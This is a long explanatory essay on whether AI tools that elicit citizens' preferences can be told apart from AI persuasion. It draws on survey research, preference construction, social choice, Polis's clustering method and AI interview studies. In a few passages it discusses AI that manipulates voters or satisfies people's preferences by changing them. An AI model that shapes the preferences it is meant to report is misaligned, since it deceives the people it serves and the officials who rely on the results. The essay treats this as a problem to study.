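# AI Persuasion and the Elicitation of Citizens' Preferences: Are They Distinct Mechanisms in Democratic Decision-Making?

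## What do elicitation and persuasion mean in a democracy?

In a democracy, elicitation means finding out what people believe, want or value so that a decision can take account of it. Votes, opinion polls and public consultations all do this. Persuasion is communication intended to change what people believe, want or do, whether by fair or unfair means. Examples include campaign speeches, advertisements and a minister's defence of a new tax.

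Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can both elicit citizens' preferences and persuade them, sometimes in one conversation. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes LLM summaries of thousands of opinions as a new way for governments to learn what citizens think and want. The review also reports a widespread fear that LLMs will write political messages persuasive enough to undermine voters' ability to decide for themselves. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), a handbook overview, similarly says that AI may bring more people into voting and deliberation but may also manipulate them. Citizens in many democracies have reason to welcome these benefits, because they see a widening gap between what the public prefers and what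 governments do, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026).

Whether elicitation and persuasion are distinct mechanisms affects how countries can regulate AI. If they are distinct, a country could welcome AI that asks citizens what they want and restrict AI that persuades them. If they overlap, a rule written for one will often cover the other unintentionally, or fail to cover it when it should.

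### What counts as success

Elicitation succeeds when it accurately reports a person's views, while persuasion succeeds when it changes those views, or the person's behaviour, in the way the persuader intended. Suppose a pollster phones a resident who opposes a new bus lane and writes down "supports the new bus lane". The pollster has made a mistake and should correct the record. A canvasser who wants the same resident's support would instead try to change the resident's mind.

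The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew a similar contrast in her book *Intention* (1957), which Michael Thompson summarises in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret* (1998). A shopper fills a basket from a shopping list while a detective follows and lists what is in the basket. If either list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit". Anscombe was writing about knowledge and action, not politics, but the analogy carries over well enough. The pollster is in the detective's position and the canvasser is in the shopper's, except that the canvasser is trying to change other people's preferences.

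The analogy also closes a gap in the definition of elicitation by requiring that the report be fitted to the person's preference, not the other way round. Suppose a council announces that residents favour the bus lane when most do not, then campaigns for a year until most do. The announcement is now accurate, but nobody would call it a good survey, because the council made it accurate by changing residents' minds.

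Let *x* be a person's view before any contact, *y* the view afterwards, and *r* the reported view. The error of an elicitation is the gap between *r* and *x*. The effect of a persuasive message is the gap between *y* and the view the person would have held by then without the message, which is why experiments on persuasion need a comparison group. Elicitation and persuasion can occur separately, as when a census records views without changing them or a television advertisement changes views without recording them. A long interview can do both, changing a person's view while recording it. Someone then has to decide whether *r* should match *x* or *y*.

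In ordinary usage, "persuade" implies success. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, as Worthington explains in *What is Persuasion?*, points out that "I persuaded her, but I failed" makes no sense, while "I tried to persuade her, but I failed" does. O'Keefe also finds that, in clear cases, the persuader intends the result, works through communication, changes a mental state, and leaves the other person some freedom. Taking a roommate's textbook is therefore not persuasion, and getting it by threatening to evict her is borderline. Researchers who study political persuasion use the word a little more loosely and count an advertisement that moves nobody as unsuccessful persuasion. The word covers both honest argument and deception, and philosophers dispute where in that range manipulation begins.

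### Beliefs, preferences and values

"What the person holds" can mean several things, which an example helps to distinguish. In an imaginary town, 1,000 voters must choose between two bus plans, A and B. Low fares matter most to 600 of them, and frequent service matters most to the other 400. Plan A in fact gives lower fares, and plan B gives more frequent service.

One of the 600 is a pensioner who rides the bus every day. Her value is low fares, her belief is that plan A is cheaper, which is true, and her preference is for A over B. (She may care about fares only because of what the money buys, but the example treats low fares as an end in itself.) If she came to believe that B was cheaper, she would prefer B without caring any less about fares. A change in either her values or her beliefs can therefore reverse her preference. If all the voters have true beliefs and vote for the plan that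 serves what matters most to them, A wins by 600 to 400.

The council could ask her which plan she wants, what she cares about, or what she expects plan A to cost. An accurate answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, if the council knows only that 600 people want plan A, it has little basis for judging whether they would prefer a plan C that its engineers propose later.

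Persuaders can choose among the same targets. A leaflet with the two fare tables targets her beliefs. A speech about hospital cleaners who wait an hour for the night bus might change how much she cares about frequency. A free ride to the polling station changes what she does but may not change her opinions.

The philosopher John Dewey drew a similar distinction in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He wrote that the person who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. Dewey was arguing against government by experts, who he thought would lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve if they became a separate class. In the bus town, the residents know best whether fares or waiting times hurt more, while a transport engineer may know better which plan will help. Dewey wanted experts to find and publish the facts,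 and ordinary people to judge what those facts meant for their common concerns, rather than just report their problems and leave the rest to experts.

### Direction and aim

People usually distinguish elicitation from persuasion by the direction in which information travels. In elicitation it goes from citizens to those in power, and in persuasion it goes the other way. Rowe and Frewer (2005) developed this idea carefully in *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms*. They listed more than 100 named methods of involving the public, criticized the inconsistent use of those names, and sorted the methods by how information flows between the public and the "sponsor", the body that commissions the exercise. In public communication, information goes from sponsor to public. In public consultation it goes from public to sponsor, and the sponsor takes it to represent "currently held opinions". In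 public participation it goes both ways, and the dialogue "serves to transform opinions" on both sides.

Their standard for a good consultation is close to the test for elicitation above. The sponsor should get as much relevant information as possible from as many of the relevant people as possible, and lose little of it in the process. A consultation can fail because people give incomplete or incorrect information, because the process distorts it, or because the sponsor misreads it or ignores parts of it. Their standard for communication does not measure persuasion, because a leaflet about plan B meets it if every voter reads and understands the leaflet, even if none of them comes to support the plan.

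People who build software for public consultation call the two directions "broadcasting" and "broad listening". Broadcasting lets one person speak to millions. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, describes broad listening as "like broadcasting in reverse", with one person listening to millions and reflecting back what they agree on, where they differ and what they suggest. Takahiro Anno, who later founded the Japanese party Team Mirai, built such a system for his run for governor of Tokyo. In *What is Broad Listening?*, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, counts the United States census and Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's statements, as strong examples and Yelp reviews as a weak one. OpenMined also says that combining broadcasting and broad listening would let one person hold a conversation with millions, which is attractive but would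 also make the two hardest to separate.

Direction turns out to be a poor guide to aim. Citizens try to persuade officials all the time, and they question them too.

| Information travels | Aim: find out what the sender holds or knows (elicitation) | Aim: change what the receiver holds or does (persuasion) |
|---|---|---|
| From citizens to officials | Officials run a census, a poll or a consultation | Citizens lobby, petition or protest |
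| From officials to citizens | Citizens file a records request or question a minister at a town hall | Officials campaign, or defend a decision in a speech |

The usual picture covers only the top left and bottom right cells. Rowe and Frewer partly recognized this, noting that representatives of the public may sometimes be the sponsors, in which case the arrows reverse. The table also leaves out a good deal, above all what citizens say to one another. In one of OpenMined's examples of broad listening, a patient wants to hear from everyone who has taken a certain medicine, and no official is involved.

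The outward form of a message also doesn't settle which cell it belongs in. A public records request takes the form of a question to officials, but Summerfield and colleagues describe a surge of such requests in many American states, some running to millions of documents, that were apparently meant to disrupt election audits rather than to get answers. A petition is mixed in another way, because its text argues for something while the number of signatures shows how many people want it.

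The two parties to an exchange can also have different aims. Suppose the council in the bus town invites comments on the two plans because it wants to know what residents think, and a company that would profit from plan B writes in to win the council over. The same letter is then part of the council's attempt to elicit views and the company's attempt to persuade. So it makes more sense to ask what each party is trying to do than to label the whole exchange. This also applies to chatbots, since the user, the developer and the organisation that deploys the chatbot may each want something different from one conversation.

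### Why a democracy needs both

The case for eliciting citizens' preferences comes almost directly from the definition of democracy. In *Polyarchy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1971) described a key characteristic of democracy as the government's "continuing responsiveness" to the preferences of its citizens, treated as political equals. A government cannot respond to preferences it does not know. Dahl inferred that citizens need unimpaired opportunities to formulate their preferences, to express them to one another and to the government, and to have the government weigh them equally, whatever their content and whoever holds them.

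Formulating preferences comes before signifying them on that list, and persuasion enters at the formulating stage. Dahl matched eight institutional guarantees that a large democracy needs to the three opportunities. Freedom of expression, alternative sources of information and political leaders' right to compete for support all appear under formulating preferences. Free and fair elections appear only from the signifying stage on. Dahl thought these connections too obvious to need explaining, but the arrangement implies that citizens work out what they want partly by listening to people who want their support.

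*On Democracy* (Dahl, 1998) makes the same pairing in different words. Its criteria for a democratic process include "effective participation", an equal chance for all members to make their views known before a decision, and "enlightened understanding", an equal chance to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences. Dahl asked why citizens who are equally qualified to govern themselves should need to learn anything first. He answered that political equality assumes people are equally qualified provided they have had adequate opportunities to learn, "by inquiry, discussion, and deliberation".

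Persuasion would still matter even if a neutral briefing on the two bus plans gave the pensioner all the facts she needs. Dewey would say that counting votes forces people to discuss, consult and persuade beforehand, whereas an appeal to force cuts this short. On the way to a majority, people modify their views to meet the objections of minorities, and the losers get a hearing and another chance next time. A neutral briefing does none of this. Whoever writes the briefing also has to decide what belongs in it, and the people most likely to notice what is missing are those who want the other plan to win.

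Argyle (2025) observes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep their authority. Ideally, policymakers and voters would weigh the evidence for a range of views and be persuaded only by the better argument. Argyle adds that this can work only if people can consider reliable information about many positions, which no single persuader has much reason to provide.

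Good elicitation and fair persuasion would not be enough for democracy. Dahl imagines an association that gives all its members an equal say, an equal vote and equal chances to learn, but lets a committee of the largest property owners decide which proposals come up. Even if every vote were counted accurately, the committee could protect its interests by blocking any proposal that threatened them. Similarly, the 600 to 400 result in the bus town does not show whether residents wanted to choose between these two plans.

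Responsiveness also has a weak point, because a government can bring policy and public preferences into line by changing either the policy or the preferences. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need public support to enact the policies they favour. It argues that the tools for moving mass opinion used to be blunt and slow, but that as AI makes persuasion cheaper, public preferences become less of a fixed constraint on elites and more something they choose. How far this happens depends on how well AI persuades, which a formal model cannot establish. But a council that talked its voters into plan B and then built it would be responsive to their preferences in the literal sense of Dahl's phrase. If anything in Dahl's account rules that out, it is the requirement that citizens have an unimpaired opportunity to formulate their preferences, which makes sense only if they can form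 preferences in some way that the government does not control.

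## Do citizens have preferences before anyone asks?

We can measure an elicitation by the gap between the reported view *r* and the person's earlier view *x* only if the person had an earlier view. The pensioner who rides the bus every day surely had one. But suppose an interviewer phones a resident who never takes the bus and has not heard of either plan. If she makes up her mind during the call, there is no earlier view to compare her answer with, and it is harder to say how interviewing her differs from canvassing her. Since the 1960s, political scientists and psychologists have found that many people have no view before they are asked, even on questions that politicians have argued about for years.

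### Answers that change between interviews

The best-known evidence comes from Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used a study in which interviewers asked the same people the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, usually two years apart, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

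Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third just as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been changing their minds between interviews, the second should have predicted the third better, because there was less time for change. He inferred that on any given issue the public divides into people with a firm view, who never change it, and people with no view, who answer more or less at random. More time between interviews would not make either group's answers less consistent. This "black and white" model fitted the answers almost perfectly on whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power. It fitted other questions less well, and Converse supposed that a small number of people had really changed their minds on those.

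The model is discouraging for pollsters. If a question fitted it exactly and 13 in 20 people gave the same answer when asked twice, only six of the 20 would hold a firm view. The other 14 would be guessing, and half of them would repeat their answer by chance.

Converse had evidence against the objection that the questions were badly written. He found that people who had brought up a subject such as race without prompting gave much steadier answers on that subject, almost as steady as party loyalty, and a badly written question should have confused them too. He called the people who care about a given issue its "issue public". None of the eight issue publics he sketched included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than 20%. His claim was therefore narrower than its reputation suggests, since he found that many citizens had real opinions about some issues but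 few had them about everything a pollster might ask.

### Whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, offered another explanation for why people's survey answers change. They thought that most people who change their answers do have opinions on the subject, but that these opinions conflict.

John Zaller called the full version of the theory "Receive-Accept-Sample". People receive political messages and accept some of them, often because the messages come from a leader they trust. What they accept becomes a stock of "considerations", or reasons to favour one side of an issue. For example, someone thinking about defence spending might recall a story about waste at the Pentagon. When an interviewer calls, people sample from this stock.

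The sampling step rests on three assumptions:

1. Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues.
2. They answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.
3. Chance partly decides which ones come to mind, but recent thoughts have an advantage.

Someone who rarely thinks about an issue may have only one consideration to "average".

To test this, interviewers asked 457 Americans in May 1987, and 360 of them again in June, about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. They asked some people, just after they answered, to describe what had gone through their minds. They asked others to think aloud about both sides before answering, and roughly three quarters of this group showed some sign of conflict.

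One teacher wanted more government spending in May because the country faced a crisis in its schools. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher did not sound torn in either interview, which was common. Conflicting remarks within a single interview hardly predicted who would change their answer, but conflict across the two interviews did. On job guarantees, 91% of the people whose remarks all pointed the same way gave the same answer twice, compared with 50% of those whose remarks were evenly split, though there were only seven people in the second group. Coders disagreed about 10% to 15% of cases, and Zaller and Feldman concede that their correlations do not prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

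The theory also explains why question order matters so much. In a Cold War experiment they describe, 37% of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, the figure was 73%. The extra question presumably reminded people of fairness, since it contained no new information about communist reporters.

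Zaller and Feldman's account can be hard to tell apart from Converse's. Zaller and Feldman imagine a person for whom 80% of considerations favour one side and 20% the other, and who answers from whichever consideration comes to mind. Suppose half the electorate leans 80–20 one way and half leans 80–20 the other way. In any two interviews, 68% of people would give the same answer both times, which is close to Converse's 13 in 20 (65%). Over three interviews, 52% would never change sides, and 8% would give each of the six possible mixed sequences of answers. Converse's model produces the same figures if 36% of people have firm views and 64% toss coins. At least in this evenly balanced case, researchers could not tell from three interviews which account is right.

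But they have very different implications for elicitation. If Converse is right, the 64% have no preference for a pollster to find. Zaller and Feldman's view implies that everyone has a lean, which a single question measures badly. In that case, it makes more sense to think of *x* as a person's tendency to answer one way or the other than as a fixed position.

It also gives a campaign two ways to persuade people, by adding new considerations or by bringing forward ones they already hold. Zaller and Feldman describe television news as doing the second when it changes the standards viewers use to judge a president without permanently changing their attitudes. An interviewer can also bring existing considerations forward by accident.

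### Preferences built during the task

Asking people the same question repeatedly and averaging their answers corrects for random variation. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found an inconsistency that this would not remove.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. One pair contained these two:

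| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should also want more money for it than for the other.

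Most did the opposite. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safe bet. When students chose the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only about 6% of the time, whereas carelessness would have produced errors in both directions.

To explain this pattern, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the amount to be won, which is already in dollars, and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the odds and the losses directly. A further experiment, which varied the sizes of the possible loss and the possible win, supported this explanation. Of these two amounts, only the possible loss affected which bets people chose, and only the possible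 win affected the prices they set.

When the experimenters used a roulette wheel, real money and repeated chances to reconsider, 11 of 14 students still reversed themselves at least some of the time, so the reversals can't be dismissed as students not caring about imaginary bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same thing among patrons of a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

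The experimenters then tried to talk the 11 students out of it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenters showed how their answers could be used to take their winnings. The experimenters could sell them the long shot at their own high price, let them swap it for the safe bet they liked better, buy that bet back at their own lower price, and start again. Two refused to change and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt.

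Asking more questions would not show which answer was the real preference. More choices would give a steadier ranking by choice, and more prices would give a steadier ranking by price, but the two rankings would still disagree. The nine students who became more consistent did so only after someone had argued with them. A council could face the same difficulty if residents chose bus plan A over plan B but said they would pay more tax for B.

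The analogy is limited because Lichtenstein and Slovic picked unfamiliar bets of almost equal value, and the pensioner knows much more about her bus than the students knew about the bets. But the students were not indifferent, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

Psychologists now often say that people construct preferences when they have to choose. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, apply this idea to AI. They argue that asking about a preference can alter it, and so object to the common view that making AI systems do what people want means inferring fixed preferences and then satisfying them. In their model, a person's preferences at any moment depend on earlier preferences, beliefs and circumstances, on what the AI system does, and on how its designers present the options. A system that aims only to satisfy preferences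 could then succeed by changing them, just as a government could become "responsive" by persuading voters to agree with it. Researchers would need experiments to find out how much an AI interviewer changes the answers it collects.

### Who makes the popular will?

The economist Joseph Schumpeter raised a political version of these doubts in 1942, before most of this evidence existed. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, he argued that politicians and interest groups largely manufacture the popular will, much as advertisers create demand for a product. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) quotes a passage in which he dismisses as nonsense the idea that the people "hold a definite and rational opinion about every individual question". If Schumpeter was right, a government that surveys the public is partly measuring the effects of its own publicity.

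Zaller's earlier work supported a top-down picture of public opinion, which he reassesses in this essay 20 years later. He still thinks the evidence that leaders influence opinion is strong. He cites the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that presidents and candidates can get their supporters to adopt their positions on major issues, but that these supporters give the adopted positions little weight when they vote.

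Zaller now says that he also neglected opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes and fear of communism. Some of these do not show up in polls. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no such deep commitment, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. This suggests that Schumpeter's claim describes what people tell pollsters better than what they will act on.

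The political theorist Lisa Disch accepts that leaders shape preferences and does not treat this as a failure. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), she argues that representatives help create the constituencies they speak for. For example, pensioners, students and hospital cleaners may not think of themselves as "bus users" with common demands until a councillor campaigns on their behalf. It would be odd to criticise the councillor for not matching a demand that nobody had yet made. Disch would ask whether the political system lets people challenge what others claim in their name. This is a reasonable test, but it depends heavily on rivals being able to reach the same people with a different message.

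Citizens also form preferences by working together. ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota, includes churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and Black barbershops. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members and the barbershops supported the decision. Their leaders had spent years negotiating common goals, and they decided to stay together. The following year, the coalition helped pass a large package of social legislation. An accurate poll would have shown the members' disagreement over abortion, but it would have been less likely to show how much they were willing to set aside for one another, which they had partly worked out by negotiating.

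Even if every citizen had a complete and settled ranking of the options, it might be unclear what they want as a group. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters and three candidates:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

If the candidate with the most first choices wins, *a* wins with four votes. A "Borda count" gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, so *b* wins with 9 points, against 8 for *a* and 4 for *c*. Many people would say that *a* deserves to win because a majority ranked *a* first. Others would point out that the other three voters all ranked *a* last, and that nobody ranked *b* last.

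Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the collective will is indeterminate and that no procedure simply uncovers it. Polls and AI tools can offer only "reasonable representations" of it. These respond to real changes in what people want, but they are also interpretations and can be wrong. An ordinary poll treats a random sample as a miniature public, while Polis identifies statements that win support from people who otherwise disagree. The two methods can give different results for the same town without either being mistaken. Revel and Pénigaud therefore want officials to use such results as guidance, and warn against letting AI summaries of opinion determine binding decisions.

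This claim is limited, because some representations are still plainly false. Six of the seven voters prefer b to c, so no sensible reading of the ballots makes c the winner. A council that announced a victory for c would have failed at elicitation under either rule.

### What people bring with them

Single survey questions may make people's views look less stable than they are. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as government involvement in the economy. They found that people's views appeared more stable as they used more questions, and that this stability could approach that of party loyalty.

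For example, if the imaginary voters who lean 80–20 each answer five separate questions on an issue instead of one, and draw a fresh consideration each time, the share who come out on the same side in two interviews rises from 68% to 89%. Zaller accepts that correcting for this kind of error makes citizens' attitudes look substantially more stable and coherent.

But a council cannot infer from someone's stable outlook on "government involvement in the economy" whether they want bus plan A or B. Better survey design has not solved the problem either. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that a Harvard paper found about 23% of people switched their answers, close to an estimate of 22% from a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York. The paper found both of the usual explanations, missing opinions and faulty questions, inadequate.

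Values may be firmer than preferences about particular policies. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. They describe the values as relatively persistent, though even these shift between generations and over a lifetime. A resident with no view on either bus plan may have cared about low fares for years. If so, an interviewer who explains the plans and asks which she prefers is helping her apply a value she already holds.

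This works less well when her values conflict. Zaller and Feldman retell an interview by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild with a man called Vincent Sartori, who could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people did not deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. He had not decided how much each of his values should count, so no interviewer could have inferred his answer from them. The resident is in the same position if she cares about both low fares and the cleaners waiting for the night bus.

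A preference that a citizen forms only when asked may still be her own. A juror normally has no opinion about the defendant before the trial, and forms one only after lawyers on both sides have tried to persuade her. People still regard the verdict as hers. Whether it is hers depends on how she reached it, including whether she heard both sides and could have decided differently. Philosophers disagree about when a preference that someone else caused is authentic, but a preference is not inauthentic just because it is recent.

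Kanwal and Tran propose a test of this kind for AI systems, which they call "reflective endorsement". People looking back from the preferences they end up with should not be too dissatisfied with how the interaction went. This test is not enough on its own, because a system that changed people thoroughly enough could make them glad of the change. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation for its own sake.

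The definition of elicitation therefore needs a small change for cases where people have no earlier view. The interviewer can no longer aim to match *x*, but he can aim for an answer that depends on what the resident believes and cares about, not on what he hopes to hear. Her answer should change if she cared about frequency instead of fares, but not if the council secretly wanted plan B. A canvasser for plan B tries to get her to answer B in either case. The communist-reporter question fails as elicitation by this standard, even if nobody meant to persuade anyone, because question order had such a large effect on the result.

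### What different theories of democracy require

How much this matters depends on what democracy is for. On an aggregative theory, democracy combines citizens' preferences into a decision and counts each person equally. The absence of prior preferences is most damaging to this theory, because it leaves democracy with nothing to combine. The theory can still use issue publics, stable outlooks and strongly held views. But it gives pollsters a reason to accept "I don't know" as an answer, because averaging firm views with random answers makes opinion look more evenly divided than it is among people who have one. Even with perfect data, someone has to choose between counting rules, like the two that gave different results for the seven voters.

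Deliberative theories hold that decisions are legitimate when they come out of a fair exchange of reasons among citizens. Their supporters expect preferences to change during that exchange, so they are not much troubled that few people had a considered view at the start. In a "deliberative poll", introduced by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers question a representative sample of citizens, let them learn about an issue and discuss it, and then question them again. Persuasion is part of the process between the two rounds, and the organisers want to elicit the views people hold afterwards. In these theories, whether anyone changed the participants' minds matters less than whether they did so with reasons. The organisers can still fail at elicitation, for example by misreporting the second round, and they can fail earlier by choosing briefing materials that favour one side.

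In Schumpeter's own theory, democracy is a method of choosing leaders through a "competitive struggle for the people's vote", and need not carry out the people's views on policy. Persuasion is then a normal part of politics, and elicitation is only an accurate count of the ballots. The two are sharply distinct, since a party may talk a voter into supporting it the night before the election, but the official counting her ballot may not alter it. As Zaller points out, though, Schumpeter also said that competition leads rival politicians to offer almost the same programme. They would have little reason to do that unless voters already wanted some things more than others.

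## How does AI find out what citizens want, and how accurately?

Counting ballots records choices that voters have made. Newer tools for consulting the public may also choose which questions each person sees, ask follow-up questions, write the options, or predict answers that nobody has given. The table compares four methods, starting with those that rely most on what people said.

| Method | What goes in | What the software computes | What comes out | What researchers check it against |
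|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Votes on short statements | Groups of people who vote alike | A map of the groups, and statements with support across them | Usually nothing beyond the votes |
| AI interviews | Spoken or typed answers | Follow-up questions, then labels for topics and arguments | Transcripts and a breakdown of what people raised | Human coders and respondents' own ratings |
| Generative social choice | Opinions in people's own words | New statements, and the rating each person would give them | A short list of statements | Ratings that people actually give |
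| Simulated citizens | A profile, such as age, education and ideology | The answer or vote of a person with that profile | A synthetic poll | Answers or votes that real people report |

### Polis: voting on one another's statements

The organisation that opens a Polis conversation, called the convener, writes the first statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add short statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 conversations. The typical one had 332 participants and 128 statements, and participants cast about 33 votes each, so most people never voted on most statements.

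Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then works through four steps, none of which needs an LLM:

1. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the table to two dimensions while keeping as much of the variation in votes as it can. Each participant becomes a point on a map, and people who vote alike land close together.
2. An algorithm called k-means divides the points into groups. It assigns each point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
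3. Polis tries different numbers of groups, from two to five, and keeps the number that separates the points most cleanly, as *Bridging Systems* (2023) explains.
4. It picks out statements that win support across the groups.

Suppose six residents of the bus town vote on three statements, with + for agree and − for disagree:

| Resident | "Keep fares low, even if buses run less often" | "Run more buses, even if fares rise" | "Hold the last bus until the hospital shift ends" |
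|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | + |
| 2 | + | − | + |
| 3 | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | − | − |
| 5 | − | + | + |
| 6 | − | + | − |

The first two columns are exact opposites, so PCA combines them into one axis from low fares to frequent service. The third column becomes the other axis. Polis allows only two groups in a conversation this small, and k-means puts residents 1 to 4 in one and residents 5 and 6 in the other.

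A simple way to find common ground is to measure the share of each group that agrees with a statement and use the lowest share as the statement's score. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) calls this "max-min bridging agreement".

| Statement | All six residents | Residents 1–4 | Residents 5–6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fares | 67% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
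| More buses | 33% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Hold the last bus | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Holding the last bus ranks first, although more people support low fares. Polis uses a related measure called "group-informed consensus", which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes as a high estimated probability that people both inside and outside any given group will approve.

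The example also shows a weakness in the score. Half of the residents voted against holding the last bus, but the score does not treat them as a bloc because they are spread across both groups. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that this kind of ranking protects only groups the software has already identified.

The opinion groups Polis identifies are less stable than published reports suggest. Polis updates its map as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous map, so the result depends partly on the order of the votes. When Gelauff reran the grouping on the final votes alone, he got the reported number of groups in only 70 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, yet facilitators and journalists often present the number of groups first. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*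 (2026) adds that PCA, the method Polis uses to make the map, was not designed for agree-or-disagree data, and that some participants end up far from the centre of their own group.

Polis also influences which statements people see. When choosing the next statement to show, it favours new statements, statements that separate the groups, and statements that people have agreed with. If *A* of the *S* people who responded to a statement agreed, Polis estimates its agreement rate as (*A* + 1)/(*S* + 2) and squares this when setting its priority. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with has a rate of 11/12, and one that everyone disagreed with has a rate of 1/12. Other things being equal, Polis is then 121 times as likely to show the popular one. If a few people vote against a minority view early on, Polis may never show it to the people who share it. A bug switched the weighting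 off between March 2025 and July 2026.

Conveners have a large influence too. They decide whom to invite, and about half of those in Gelauff's sample screened every statement before letting it through. They typically wrote 23 opening statements. People disagreed with these more often than with statements from other participants (29% of votes compared with 17%), so the convener's wording may strongly influence where the groups divide.

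There is no known correct result against which to check a Polis conversation. Its great advantage over methods that predict people's views is that it records actual votes, but only from people who chose to take part. Polis also records participants as agreeing with the statements they submit, without asking them. Gelauff used participants' other votes to estimate that they would have disagreed with their own statements in 18.5% of the cases with enough data. That estimate is itself a prediction, and nobody has asked the participants whether it is right.

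### Interviews at the scale of a survey

Polis participants can respond only to statements that someone has written, whereas people in an interview can bring up whatever matters to them. Skilled interviewers are expensive, so researchers have usually had to choose between a few long conversations and many short questionnaires.

Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, tried to get both. They randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to talk with an LLM about migration by voice, by typed chat, or by whichever of the two they preferred. The researchers told the LLM to cover a set of core questions, stay neutral, and ask follow-up questions without steering. Interviews lasted about ten minutes on average. Respondents then took an ordinary survey, which included all the migration questions from Germany's main election study, and rated both the interview and the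 survey.

An LLM split the transcripts into 16,034 short units and proposed a topic and a type of argument for each. Trained researchers checked its proposals. The results show differences that a survey scale can miss. Supporters of two parties, the centre-left SPD and the pro-market FDP, gave fairly similar answers on an 11-point scale from easier to tighter immigration, averaging 5.2 and 6.6. But SPD supporters devoted 19% of what they said to social cohesion, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. In the bus town, this kind of information would help the council judge whether people who want plan A would also accept plan C.

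Wuttke and colleagues had no independent record of what respondents really thought. They could check whether human coders agreed on the labels, and they could ask respondents how well the interview captured their views. Most said it did so much better than the survey, and respondents also rated the interviewer as clear and impartial. However, these ratings come only from people who finished, and the analysis covers only 571 of the original 1,039. Respondents had to type in an identification number by hand, and the researchers could not link the interview and survey records of about a quarter of them. Others dropped out, especially those who had to use voice.

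Many of those who finished would still rather take an ordinary survey next time. This was most common among people who typed, and their answers got shorter after about the tenth exchange. All the respondents belonged to online survey panels, and many Germans already have plenty to say about migration. A technical question about bus contracts might produce much less detailed interviews. In a pre-test with the same instructions, GPT-5 asked too many questions and lost focus, so the researchers kept the older GPT-4o for typed interviews.

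An LLM can also use a transcript to predict a person's position on a specific proposal. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) used 45-minute voice interviews to predict Americans' support for three workplace policies, including a $30 minimum wage. The predictions matched people's stated positions 82% of the time. This was a fairly easy test, because the interviewer had asked about the same three topics. But no method can be expected to match perfectly, since some people give a different answer when asked the same question again.

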